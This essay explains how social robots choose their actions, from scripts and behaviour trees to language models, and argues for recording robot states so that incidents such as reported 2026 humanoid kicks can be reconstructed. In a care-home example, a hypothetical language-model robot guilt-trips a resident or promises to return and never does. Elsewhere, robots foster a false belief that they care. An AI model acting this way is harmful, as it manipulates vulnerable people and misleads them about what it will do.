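# Social robots that make their own decisions, and why their incidents have to be reconstructed

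## What a social robot is and how it chooses its actions

A social robot is built to interact directly with people in places made for people, such as homes, shops, schools and hospitals. Examples include Paro, a robotic baby seal with synthetic fur, and NAO, a small humanoid used in many research studies. Others work as receptionists, waiters and museum guides. Many social robots choose their own actions based on what their sensors detect. If a social robot hurts or fails somebody, the people affected will want to know why it acted as it did. The answer depends on whether the robot was acting on its own and, if so, what kind of software chose the action.

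Researchers usually use "social" in a narrow sense. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro, 2019) counts a robot as social if it has at least one of six abilities from an older list: communicating in language or through movement, light or sound; expressing or perceiving emotion; having a distinctive personality; modelling social aspects of people; learning social skills; and maintaining relationships. *The Design Space of Social Robots* (Skillicorn, 2018) quotes a stricter definition from 2004, which requires the robot to be at least semi-autonomous and to follow the behavioural norms that people around it expect. A robot puppet controlled by a hidden person would count as social under the list of abilities but not under the 2004 definition.

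In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) define social robots more broadly than usual, as they acknowledge. They count any robot that operates in human environments and interacts directly with people, including smart toys and self-driving cars. A care robot that talks is a social robot under either definition.

Winfield and colleagues contrast social robots with an earlier wave of factory arms, warehouse vehicles, bomb-disposal robots and Mars rovers. A factory arm typically works inside a safety cage, in a space designed for it, with trained operators. A social robot stands next to its user, who may be a child or a frail adult and has had about as much preparation as people need to use a dishwasher. This contrast is a little too simple, because the same paper cites a Finnish study of severe industrial accidents, in which ordinary production work required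 people to step inside the robot's working area.

### What autonomy means

A robot is autonomous to the degree that it, rather than a person, chooses its next action. The international standards organisation ISO (2025) defines autonomy similarly in its draft robotics vocabulary, as the ability to perform intended tasks based on the robot's current state and sensing, without human intervention.

Baraka and colleagues stress that autonomy depends on how much human intervention a robot needs, so a robot that chats with residents all day can still be highly autonomous. Autonomy doesn't require free will or much intelligence. A traditional manufacturing machine, for example, may run with no human help and very little intelligence. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, treat a robot as pursuing a goal if it has an internal representation of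 that goal, even if it has no self-awareness.

Kim and colleagues also went through 500 research papers to see how they used the term "autonomous". In 238 of them it was only a label. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 of those it meant that no human operator was involved while the robot ran. The taxonomy separates this from how much of the robot's behaviour its programmers left open before it started running. A robot that plays recorded sentences with nobody at the controls has a lot of autonomy in the first sense but almost none in the second, because a programmer fixed every sentence beforehand.

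### The loop of sensing, deciding and acting

Every robot collects data from sensors, runs some internal process on the data, and sends commands to motors and loudspeakers. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) give this description, which they call a simplification, in the draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. An ethical black box is a recorder for robots, modelled on the aircraft flight data recorder. The controller is the software that runs the internal process, turning what the robot senses into what it does or says.

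The controller works only from estimates of the room, such as a person's distance of about a metre or the words that speech recognition produced from a microphone signal. It uses these estimates to select an action and issue a command. The motors carry out the command with varying accuracy, so the ISO vocabulary has separate terms for the position that a program commands and the position that the robot attains. New sensor readings then come in and the loop repeats, many times a second for movement and more slowly for conversation.

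A hypothetical example helps to compare controllers. A robot in a care home is assigned to remind a resident to take her nine o'clock medicine. When it does, she answers, "Leave me alone." The robot can repeat the reminder, withdraw, or call staff. Repeating the reminder could prevent a missed dose, which may harm her. Withdrawing would give her the peace she is entitled to. Calling staff could bring in a nurse, who may know things about her that the robot has no data on.

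### Fixed scripts and state machines

The simplest controller is a fixed script, a list of actions with times attached. *10 Years of Human-NAO Interaction Research*, a 2021 review, describes scripted robots as following set patterns whatever happens around them. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (Maure and Bruno, 2025) reviewed 70 studies of robots that help people through social contact, and one of those robots spoke from a script regardless of what it sensed from the user. If the care robot has a script with reminders at 9:00, 9:05 and 9:10, it repeats the reminder at 9:05 whatever the resident answered at 9:00.

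A state machine adds memory and conditions. At any moment the robot is in one of a finite number of states, such as "reminding", "waiting" or "calling staff", and an event moves it from one to another. In symbols,

next state = δ(current state, event),

where δ is a table that a programmer has filled in. The current state, the event and the table together fix what happens next. One row might read: in "reminding", on a refusal, go to "waiting" for fifteen minutes. Another might send a second refusal to "calling staff". With those rows in place the care robot withdraws, and fetches a nurse if she refuses again.

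The robot's next action depends on whether her words count as a refusal. Some of the robots in Maure and Bruno's sample accepted only a handful of answers, such as "yes", "understood" and "no". Such a robot may have no match for "leave me alone", and its table may send every unmatched answer back to "reminding". The resident would think the robot was insisting, when it repeated the reminder only because the table had no row for her answer.

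State machines are an old technology and still common. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) describes them as the de facto standard for modelling robot behaviour.

### Behaviour trees and planners

A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in order of priority, and the software rechecks them at a steady rate. Each check, or "tick", starts at the root of the tree and passes down through its branches. Every node it reaches returns success, failure or running. A "sequence" node works through its children in order and stops at the first that returns failure or running. A "fallback" node tries its children in order until one returns success or running. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) says that a behaviour tree differs from a state machine because it goes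 back to the root each time instead of carrying on from its previous state.

Filippone and colleagues write out a small mission as both a behavior tree and a state machine. The robot must find a ball, approach it unless it is already close, grasp it, and put it down. If nothing interferes, the two robots would look identical. But if somebody kicks the ball away during the grasp, a tree that rechecks whether the ball is close on the next tick sends the robot after it. A state machine needs a transition written for that event, and without one the robot may keep trying to grasp a ball that is no longer there.

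Developers use the same property to protect people. The robot in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) presses door buttons and carries loads through doorways. Its tree drops the task and puts the robot on standby as soon as a person enters the workspace. Trees are also widely used. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) describes one software library for them as the de facto standard in robotics and notes that Nav2, a common navigation package, uses them.

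For the care robot, a fallback node might have these branches, in this order:

1. If it is past 10:00 and nobody has confirmed the dose, call staff.
2. If the resident has refused within the last fifteen minutes, stay away.
3. If the dose is due, remind her.

If a woman refuses the robot's reminder at 9:02, the robot withdraws and reminds her again at 9:17. If she keeps refusing, it calls staff at 10:00. If the top two branches of its behavior tree were swapped, a refusal at 9:50 would make the robot withdraw for 15 minutes and delay the call until 10:05. The order of the branches and the conditions at that tick determine the action, so a programmer who moves one line changes how the robot weighs leaving her undisturbed against protecting her health.

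A planner works differently, because nobody writes the sequence of actions down. Designers describe each available action by what must be true before it and what it changes. *CABTO* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, uses the usual notation: a state *s* is a set of facts, and an action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), facts it adds, add(*a*), and facts it deletes, del(*a*). If *s* contains pre(*a*), the planner expects the action to lead to

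*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

The planner then searches for a chain of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. Suppose the care robot has three actions. "Remind" requires the fact "resident willing" and adds "dose taken" to the state. "Wait outside" adds "resident willing", and "call staff" adds "staff informed". After the refusal, "resident willing" is no longer in the state. If the goal is "dose taken", the shortest plan is to wait outside and then remind her. If the goal is instead "dose taken or staff informed", the shortest plan is to call staff. The present state, the action descriptions, the goal and the search method together determine the next action.

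The descriptions can also be wrong; waiting outside, for example, may not make anyone willing. The formal setup in *CABTO* separates an action's intended effect from its actual one.

Hierarchical planners, a related type, use rules supplied by their designers to break a large task into smaller ones until the robot can execute each one. Filippone and colleagues report that these planners are not yet widely used in robotics.

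### Learned movement controllers

Walking, reaching and steering through a crowded corridor are hard to write down as rules, so developers often train a neural network to do them. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs resemble what the person did. In reinforcement learning, the network controls a robot, usually a simulated one at first, and training adjusts the weights to favor behavior that scores highly, such as staying upright or reaching the door.

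The network takes in the current sensor readings (joint angles, distances, perhaps a camera image), computes motor targets from them, and repeats this a fraction of a second later. The weights and the readings determine the next movement, along with a random draw in some designs. An engineer can print out every weight, but none of them is a rule for what to do when a walking frame is in the way.

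Such a controller normally determines how the care robot does something, after another program has chosen what it does. For example, a behaviour tree selects "withdraw", and the learned controller determines how fast the robot turns and how far it stays from the resident's feet. Developers could also train a network to make the choice itself, perhaps using recordings of nurses whose patients refuse medicine. The network might then score repeating at 0.25, withdrawing at 0.45 and calling staff at 0.30, and the robot would withdraw. A hoarser voice or a darker room would change the inputs and might make calling staff score highest, although nobody wrote a rule about voices or lighting.

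### Language models and vision-language-action models

A language model is a neural network trained on text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To use such a model in a robot, developers give it standing instructions, a transcript of the conversation, a summary of the sensor data and a list of commands it may issue, such as "go to" or "call staff". Other software turns the output into speech and movement. The robot's next action therefore depends on the model's weights (the numbers set during training), all the text supplied and often chance in how the words are picked. The same words from the same resident can get a different response on another day because the transcript has changed.

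A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements, commonly as a short sequence of positions for the arm and gripper. In the purest designs, a single network turns these inputs into motion, without a separate step in which the software selects an action such as "withdraw" from a list.

In the care home, a language model instructed to value both the medicine and the resident's wishes might produce "Of course, I'll come back in a quarter of an hour," together with a command to withdraw and set a timer. It might also produce the sentence without the command, so that the robot promises to return and never does. Or it might produce a fourth option that no designer listed, such as telling her that her daughter would be disappointed. A vision-language-action model instructed to "offer the resident her tablets" can adjust the arm's movements to her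 refusal only if it receives her words as input and its training gave it some way to respond to refusals. Otherwise the arm may hold out the cup again.

There is little evidence on how widely social robots use these models. Maure and Bruno's sample, which runs from January 2019 to July 2023, contains no robot capable of open-ended conversation by itself, and they attribute this mostly to the period covered. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that combines a language model with a behaviour tree. The system interprets the person's request, then selects a ready-made behaviour based on that interpretation and the tree's active node. On a robot of this type, the model would only have to classify "leave me alone" as a refusal, and the order of the tree's branches would determine how the robot responds.

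Commercial practice also varies. Filippone and colleagues found no agreed standard for specifying what robots should do. Industrial vendors mostly use their own graphical languages, while a few companies, including the humanoid maker PAL Robotics, have begun to explore state machines, behaviour trees and hierarchical planners. These methods can be combined, so one robot may well use several, such as a language model for conversation, a behaviour tree to set priorities and a trained network to control the wheels.

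### Remote operation and mixed control

A remote operator, rather than the robot's controller, may also have made the choice. In remote operation, a person at a distance controls some or all of the robot's actions, and the people near the robot may not know that the operator exists. Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, set out levels that run from remote operation to full autonomy. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* (2021) gives more detail on part of this range. Under direct control, the operator makes every movement, as in remote surgery. Under semi-autonomy, the operator steps in occasionally and leaves the robot to execute larger actions. At the other end from direct control, operators write a program and send it to the robot, as they do for a Mars rover's whole day.

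Researchers call the hidden version the "Wizard of Oz" method. An experimenter out of sight operates the robot while the participant may believe that it acts alone. Maure and Bruno record two criticisms of the method, that it deceives the participant and that it is really two people communicating through a machine, not human-robot interaction.

Kim and colleagues call it exchanged control when a person and a robot take turns. Their example is someone who carries a robot vacuum cleaner from room to room and lets it clean each one unaided. In simultaneous control, both act at once. The ISO vocabulary covers this under "semi-autonomous mode", in which a person's steering can override the program, or the program can override the person to avoid a collision.

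A single grade for the whole robot hides most of this, so it is more informative to judge autonomy function by function. Maure and Bruno did so for their 70 studies:

| Function | Robot system handled it | Human handled it | Not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 48.6% | 24.3% | 27.1% |
| Hearing | 28.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Touch | 52.9% | 0% | 47.1% |
| Movement | 67.1% | 24.3% | 8.6% |
| Speech and sound | 58.6% | 17.1% | 24.3% |

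More than a third of the robots that used hearing relied on a person to do the listening. Fully autonomous robots were used in 68.6% of the studies, semi-autonomous robots in 17.1% and non-autonomous robots in 14.3%. These shares probably overstate autonomy in the field as a whole, because the search terms favoured papers on artificial intelligence. The shares also depend on how Maure and Bruno coded the studies. They counted a function as human if a human and the robot shared it, and they counted a robot as fully autonomous even if it ran entirely on handwritten behaviours.

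Suppose the resident says "leave me alone", and an operator in another city hears her through the care robot's microphone and presses a button marked "withdraw". She sees the same retreat that the behaviour tree would have produced. In another case, the robot might recognise her words by itself while the operator picks the reply from a list of prepared sentences. The robot would then be listening autonomously while a person chose its reply, but nobody could learn this from the label "semi-autonomous".

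### Accountability, responsibility, liability and explanation

If the care robot withdrew, no call went out to staff, and the resident fell ill after missing her dose, her family might ask for four things.

An **explanation** is an account of what caused the robot to act as it did, such as the refusal branch standing above the staff branch. It can be complete without blaming anyone.

**Responsibility** belongs to the people who can fairly be blamed for what they did or failed to do. They might be the programmer who set the order of the branches or the manager who switched off the staff alert. Some philosophers think a machine can cause harm for which no human is fairly responsible, and call this a responsibility gap.

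**Accountability** is the duty of a person or organisation to explain what happened, be judged on it and bear the consequences. The care home may be accountable to the family and to its regulator even if the manufacturer made the mistake.

**Liability** is a legal duty to pay for the harm, which some laws impose even when nobody was at fault.

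## Why a robot's own choices make incidents hard to explain

The family in the care home will ask first why the robot withdrew, because they can't fairly blame anyone until they know. When a kettle burns someone, an engineer can take it apart and look for the broken part. A robot that selects its own actions may have no broken part, and whatever caused its action may have disappeared by the time anybody looks. This is the starting point of the argument for reconstruction, meaning the work of establishing after an incident what a robot sensed, decided and did, and why:

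1. The robot's action depended on what it sensed, what it had in memory and which program it was running at that moment.
2. Those states vanish. New sensor readings replace the old ones within a fraction of a second, and nobody can get them back unless the robot saved them.
3. The people nearby saw the robot move and heard it speak, but they didn't see what made it do so.
4. Design documents describe what the robot would do in each state, and a video shows what it did. Neither reveals which state it was in.
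5. So several explanations survive, and eliminating the wrong ones usually takes a record made at the time.

Most of the weight rests on the claim that design documents and video can't settle the matter even in combination. To see why, treat the controller as a function,

*a* = *f*(*s*, *m*, *p*),

where *a* is the action, *s* the sensor data, *m* the contents of memory and *p* the program running at the time. The designers know *f*, at least roughly, and a video supplies *a*. Explaining the incident means working backwards from *a* to *s*, *m* and *p*, and many different combinations produce the same *a*.

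Suppose the care robot turned round and left at 9:02. Its behaviour tree would make it leave if the resident refused her medicine, but it might also have left because its battery was low, because its speech recogniser mistook a line from the television for a refusal, or because a remote operator pressed "withdraw". A corridor camera would record the same retreat in each case, so the home couldn't tell from the footage alone whether, for example, to charge the robot more often or talk to the operator.

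The argument is weaker for simple robots. A robot that follows a fixed script ignores the state *s*, so anyone with the script and a clock can work out why it spoke at 9:05. The argument is stronger for learned controllers and language models, because small changes in their input can change the result. Robots lose their states only because of how people build them, and a manufacturer could choose to save those states.

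Even a good record may leave gaps. Winfield and colleagues describe an invented case in which an elderly woman called Rose falls at home and her robot raises no alarm. A paramedic notices the robot moving around the flat in what looks to him like an aimless way. Data from its recorder show that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the home's sensors, and that some of its own sensors were producing errors. But investigators learn the likely cause of those errors only when they interview the cleaner, who had been wiping the robot down with disinfectant.

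### The shop in Saratov

In late summer 2026, an incident with a humanoid robot in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, gave the public a real case to debate. The shop, Volga Store, used the robot, named Semyon or Syoma for short, as an attraction and a sort of sales consultant. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, the shop posted footage of the incident on Instagram on 31 August. A customer shakes hands with an employee, then holds out his hand to the robot. When it doesn't respond, he pushes it lightly. The robot moves towards him, swinging its arms and kicking, and keeps coming as he backs away. It then appears to turn towards the employees trying to stop it, until one grabs it from behind. No injuries were reported.

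The shop's only known account is a joking post, quoted in the Czech report *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem* from Aktuálně.cz. In it, the shop said that Syoma was having his emotions restarted and that the customer had got away with a slight fright and perhaps a new iPhone. The technology site ENTER.CO found no public technical explanation and no confirmation of the robot's model. The date is also uncertain. Aktuálně.cz dates the post to a Wednesday, and the shop wrote that the incident happened "yesterday", which would be a Tuesday. But the footage was online by Monday 31 August, so if the post went up later that week, the footage would have appeared before the incident happened.

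Mint lists four possible causes: a balancing response, a fault in the sensors that track the robot's orientation, remote control, and a staged promotional video. ENTER.CO adds a routine that somebody programmed in advance. Each would leave different evidence:

| Explanation | Recorded data that would separate it from the rest |
|---|---|
| Balance recovery | Motion sensors show the body really tipping after the push, and the motor commands counter that tilt. No stored routine is active and no remote command arrives. |
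| Sensor fault | The orientation readings disagree with the joint positions and camera images, so the balance software was correcting a fall that wasn't happening. |
| Stored routine | The decision record, the part of the log that states which action the software selected, gives the routine's name and start time. The joint movements match the stored sequence. |
| Remote control | Commands from a handset or over the network arrive just before the movements. |
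| Staging | The robot's data can't prove it alone. Useful evidence would include rehearsals earlier in the log, uncut camera footage, and messages between the shop and the customer. |

Balance recovery is more plausible than it may sound, because a two-legged robot that is pushed has to shift its body fast and may have to take a step, which can look like a lunge. A possible precedent involves the G1, a small humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. 24.hu's *Brutálisan hasba rúgott egy kisgyereket egy robot Kínában* (2026) reproduces a February post by the commentator Eren Chen, who wrote that a G1 had kicked someone in the nose while trying to stand up after a fall. Chen said the robot's training had taught it to do whatever it takes to get up, and he blamed the kick on that, but he offered no data from the robot.

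NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) describes a similar case at a school sports day in Xinjiang, in north-west China, where a robot tripped, fell and began throwing kung-fu kicks at the performers around it. The kicks could equally have been attempts to stand up or part of a kung-fu routine that kept running after the fall, and it is hard to tell which by eye.

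In Saratov, balance recovery doesn't explain as well why the robot seemed to turn towards the employees, although anyone who grabs a robot also pushes it. A stored fighting routine would better explain the arm swings and kicks. ENTER.CO notes that Unitree offers combat routines and remote control for the G1, but this is relevant only if Syoma is a G1. There is little direct evidence of remote control. In *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store*, Ameesha S (2026) quotes a social media user who claimed that people already control such robots remotely, and points out that the video doesn't establish that the robot decided to retaliate.

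There is more evidence for staging. Jin (2026), in the Russian report *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине*, points out that a woman behind the counter hardly reacts while the robot fights. This is weak evidence, since she may have seen the robot flail before. It matters more that the shop, according to Aktuálně.cz, features the robot heavily in its advertising and has published a comic series in which Syoma goes on a date. But the robot could still have malfunctioned, and the shop could have joked about it afterwards.

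Some of the five explanations can be true together. For example, an employee might have pressed a button to start a stored routine in front of an audience that included a customer who was in on it. The robot's log would contain a remote command and a named routine, just as it would if the employee had pressed the button by mistake. The two cases differ in what the people intended, which the robot's sensors don't measure.

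Winfield and colleagues list the data they would want a recorder to save on Pepper, a social robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. The list includes accelerometer and camera data, motor commands, joint positions, the state of the network connection and the software's high-level decisions. These records would make it much easier to tell a true loss of balance from a sensor fault or a stored routine. But the list has no separate entry for commands from a remote operator, which would be one of the first things to check in Saratov.

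### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a G1 was performing martial arts at an amusement park in the botanical garden of Urumqi, Xinjiang. 星岛头条's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), a Hong Kong report, describes the robot punching, kicking and moving steadily forward among the children until it turned and kicked a boy of about six, who doubled over. The robot then stopped performing and stepped back. A parent of the boy later said he was all right.

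Reports disagree about who was in control:

- 林, in *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任*, citing the Chinese newspaper Dahe Bao, attributes to the parent the statement that the person in charge of the park was operating the robot.
- 自由時報's *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Chinese coverage, gives the same claim as plain fact, without attributing it to the parent.
- Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, a Polish article, says that the robot was apparently running a sequence programmed beforehand and that the child was in the wrong place.
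- NDTV quotes a commenter who asks who is responsible when a robot harms someone, and who tells readers to assume for this purpose that the robot was autonomous.

The parent's account is the most specific, and it makes full autonomy doubtful. But the parent also said that children play at the park by themselves and that another parent had supplied the evidence, so it isn't clear how much this parent saw. Other outlets that repeated the account don't corroborate it if they all relied on the same statement.

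The operator and a stored sequence may also both have been involved. A person can start a martial arts routine with one button, and the robot then carries out each kick while its balance software keeps it upright. At least three choices matter: starting the show, kicking at that moment, and moving forward to where the boy stood. The operator may have made all of them or only the first. To find out, an investigator would need timestamped records of the handset's commands, the name of the routine and the robot's position.

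No one appears to have published such data. The parent said the police had dealt with the matter. When Dahe Bao rang the park on 3 June, the park hung up and then stopped answering, and staff at the local authority responsible for it said the people in charge were busy. The park did post videos of the robot wearing a sign with an apology and a statement blaming its master, Zhang Sanfeng, a legendary martial artist.

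Even when someone is holding a remote control, a witness may not be able to tell whether the person or the robot started an action. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) relays a Reuters report from September about a humanoid in China that kicked its own developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick, and the robot finished with something like a bow. The bow suggests that the robot was playing a stored routine to its end. The developer may have started the routine himself and stood too close, or the robot may have started it when he wanted something else.

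### Five reasons to expect more incidents

Winfield and colleagues predicted in 2020 that social robots would have more accidents than industrial ones, for each robot in use. They gave five reasons, and only some of them have to do with the robot's choices:

1. **Social robots work close to people.** This concerns closeness alone. A remote-controlled puppet of the same weight and strength would be just as dangerous to stand beside.
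2. **Their users have little or no training.** Again the problem is mainly who is near the robot. Choice makes it somewhat worse, because an untrained person is less likely to recognise that the robot has begun to act on a mistake.
3. **People are unpredictable and their surroundings are messy.** This is the reason that most clearly concerns autonomy. Designers can't foresee every situation in a kitchen, so the controller has to select actions in situations that nobody tested. A remote operator would face the same mess, but with human judgement.
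4. **Social robots can cause more kinds of harm.** Besides physical injury, the paper lists deception, excessive trust, over-reliance, and violations of privacy or dignity. These depend on interaction more than on distance, and a hidden human operator could cause most of them too.
5. **Their roles expose people to new risks.** A robot might help an elderly person to live alone or support the development of a child with autism. Autonomy matters here when the role leaves the robot alone with someone, since nobody else is there to notice a bad choice.

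This is a forecast, and the paper has little data to test it. Its search of an American workplace safety database found 43 robot accidents since 1984, 29 of them fatal. The only injury it reports from a social robot outside the car industry is that of a toddler whose leg was bruised by a security robot in a shopping mall, and the paper could include that case only because a national newspaper had covered it. The humanoid incidents of 2026 also drew attention because people filmed them and the videos spread, so they are little help in estimating how often robots hurt people per hour of use.

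The five reasons also support a narrower conclusion than the argument for reconstruction does. Closeness to people and untrained users are good grounds for building lighter robots and keeping children back, but they don't make an incident harder to explain. Incidents are hard to explain because the robot makes its own choices, and that would still be true if social robots turned out to be safer than factory arms.

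### Harm through conversation

A kick usually leaves a bruise and is quite often caught on video, but if a robot says something harmful to a person who is alone with it, that person's memory may be the only evidence. The robot's words can also be harmless in themselves and do damage only because of the circumstances in which it said them.

A robot may give bad advice because it misheard someone. Suppose the resident in the care home says, "I've not had my tablets," and the speech recogniser turns this into "I've now had my tablets." The robot replies that she needn't take any more until the evening. Anyone who later reads the transcript will find a sensible answer to what she apparently said. Winfield and colleagues want a recorder to keep both the raw audio and the recogniser's text, and in a case like this either one alone would mislead an investigator.

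Mishearing is only one possible cause. The robot may have had an old copy of her prescription. A language model may have received the right words and prescription and still produced a false statement. Or a remote operator may have clicked the wrong prepared sentence. Telling these apart would require the audio, the text, the prescription data as it stood that morning, everything the software gave the language model, and a record of whether a person or a program selected the reply.

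Deception is harder to trace to a particular sentence. In the paper's example, a user comes to believe that the robot cares for them. A soft voice and large eyes might encourage that belief whatever the robot says, and its words can add to it. For example, a child might tell a talking toy that she is lonely and hear that it misses her while she's at school. A scriptwriter may have written that line, in which case every child with the toy may hear it and the company can delete it. But if a language model generated it, perhaps only this child heard it, and her parents may not hear it again when they tell the toy the same thing. Without a record, they can't tell whether the line was scripted or generated.

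Over-reliance may develop too gradually to be traced to a single moment. After months of correct reminders, the resident might stop keeping her own chart of tablets, then come to harm on the first day the robot misses a reminder. The missed reminder is easy to time. But a recorder that overwrites old data, as Winfield and colleagues propose, could keep all the data from that day and lose the data from the months in which she came to depend on the robot.

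Winfield and colleagues derive these harms from the roles that robots play and do not count how often they occur. They also cite BS 8611, a 2016 British guide that lists 20 ethical hazards, including deception and addiction, but the list describes only what could go wrong. Not every safety standard covers all the products concerned. ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, covers mobile servant robots but excludes toys.

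### Force and proximity

Even if this is true of conversation, someone could object that the robot's choices matter little for physical injuries. A metal leg can hurt anyone within reach, whoever or whatever controls it. On this view, we should limit the leg's force and keep people back.

The Chinese cases support the objection. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a news magazine report, describes an incident in November 2025 in which a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made a mistake with the controls. In Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall knocked over an elderly spectator during a show. The reported cause was that it had left its preset path. The cause of the Urumqi incident is in dispute. None of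 the three venues had a physical barrier, and a solid one might have protected all three victims.

Venues can also use barriers without having to explain what the robot was doing. Huang Nan, who runs operations at an amusement park, told the magazine that his staff clear the crowd before any large movement and put both an operator and a safety officer at every show. Other venues keep the robot on a stage or put up a cordon. He said the industry has no common standard and that all of this depends on people's goodwill. A regulator could make these measures compulsory now without examining the robots' controllers.

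The objection is right about what to do first, but we can't count on being able to look up "who or what controls the leg" later if we need it. In Xiangyang, the museum attributed the kick to "operator error". The operator worked for the technology company that supplied the show and was, according to the museum, still in training. The girl's family repeatedly asked for proof of his qualifications and training, and received none. The museum may well be correct, but the family can't check, and someone still has to establish whether the robot or a person chose the kick.

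The right response depends on whether the operator or the software chose the kick. If the operator pressed the wrong button, the company should train its operators and perhaps move the button. If the software selected the kick, every robot with the same software may do it again, including those far from Xiangyang. Keeping people at a distance also won't work when a robot's job is to hand someone a cup.

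Factory accidents suggest that, even with heavy machines, the danger comes partly from workers misjudging what the robot is about to do, and not only from its force and closeness. The Finnish study that Winfield and colleagues cite analysed 25 severe accidents between 1989 and 2006. In most of them the robot moved in a way the worker didn't expect, and only about a fifth happened while the machine was running automatically without a disturbance.

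The reply has a limit, though, because investigators might need only a timed list of handset commands and routine names to find out whether a person or a program selected a kick. That is much less than a recording of everything the robot saw and heard, or an explanation of why a neural network produced one output and not another. Such a list might settle most of the argument about Urumqi. It would help the family in the care home much less, because they already know that nobody pressed a button. They want to know why the robot treated "leave me alone" as a reason not to call a nurse.

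## The case for a recorder and an investigation

The family could find out why if, at 9:02, the care robot had saved its interpretation of what it heard and the branch of the behaviour tree it then took. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that every robot have an ethical black box, which would continuously store its sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and that nobody could establish accountability without knowing this. They also thought the public was unlikely to trust robots that lacked one.

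Five years later, in the 2022 draft standard, Winfield and colleagues made the point more bluntly, explaining that they chose the word "ethical" to stress that deploying a social robot without a recorder "would be irresponsible".

A recorder wouldn't have prevented the accident. The best argument for including one is that only the manufacturer or the operator can record the robot's internal states, and they have to arrange it before anything goes wrong. The resident can't do it, and neither can her family, a paramedic or the police. Without a recorder, as Winfield and colleagues pointed out in 2020, the family depends entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill, and even a willing manufacturer may have no data to examine. Meanwhile, other households go on living with the same robot and perhaps the same fault. The technology isn't new. Larger aircraft have carried recorders since 1958, and modern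 ones store more than 1,000 parameters.

The strength of this argument depends on how hard the record is to replace. Winfield wrote in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) that investigating robot accidents without a recorder would be "more or less impossible". The draft standard's softer phrase, "difficult, if not impossible", is easier to defend because investigators can also interview people, inspect the robot and read its design documents.

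The same group insists on those other sources. In 2019, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues wrote in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that the black box makes people safer only when it is used within a social process of investigation. They didn't want anyone to accept the robot's record of its own actions without checking it. They also expected two runs of the same scenario to leave different data, since a social robot's actions depend on what the people around it do. In the care home, a log entry of "resident refused" would show only how the software classified a sound, so someone would still have to ask the resident what she said.

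Winfield began coding a recorder in early 2021, using a small wheeled robot called the e-puck as his test robot. He logged its two motors, eight infrared sensors, battery level and current decision. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) mentions another model recorder, for a robot called MIRO, and announces the draft standard that came out of this work, numbered 0.1 and open for comment. The project later presented the draft to policymakers at a parliamentary roundtable, according to the University of Oxford, but no second draft seems to have followed. The recorder stayed in use, and in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) gave its data to volunteers investigating a staged accident.

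### How the recorder works

The draft describes software that can run inside the robot's controller or as a separate process connected to the robot over a network. It records, with the date and time, what the robot sensed, what it decided, what it told its motors to do and what the motors did.

Data flow only from the robot to the recorder. The recorder must never affect what the robot does, so investigators needn't wonder whether it helped to cause the accident. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this rule conflicts with one of the benefits they claim for the recorder, which is that a user could ask the robot "Why did you just do that?" and get an answer. To answer from its log, the robot's control system would have to read the recorder, and data would then flow from the recorder to the robot.

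The recorder keeps three types of record:

- One **meta data** record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the recorder, and gives the name and contact details of a responsible person. The robot's version number, serial number and operator are optional.
- One **data data** record works as an index. It gives the number of records stored, the dates and times of the oldest and the newest, and the place in memory where the next one will go.
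- Many **robot data** records hold what happened. They take up nearly all the space.

The size of the memory limits how many robot data records the recorder can hold. When the memory is full, the recorder writes the next record over the oldest one. If it holds *n* records and writes *r* of them per second, it covers the last *n*/*r* seconds. For comparison, a flight data recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours, and a car's event recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. The draft describes no way to freeze the memory after an incident, so unless someone stops the recorder, it gradually overwrites the evidence.

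The most useful fields in a robot data record are these:

| Field | What it stores | What it could show after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| actD and actV | The value commanded for a motor and the value it reached | Whether the software ordered a kick or a motor failed |
| gyrV and accV | Rotation and acceleration | Whether the robot was really tipping over |
| micI and camF | A sound clip and a still picture | What a person said and where they stood |
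| txtC and txtR | A command to the robot as text, and its reply | What the speech recogniser made of the sound |
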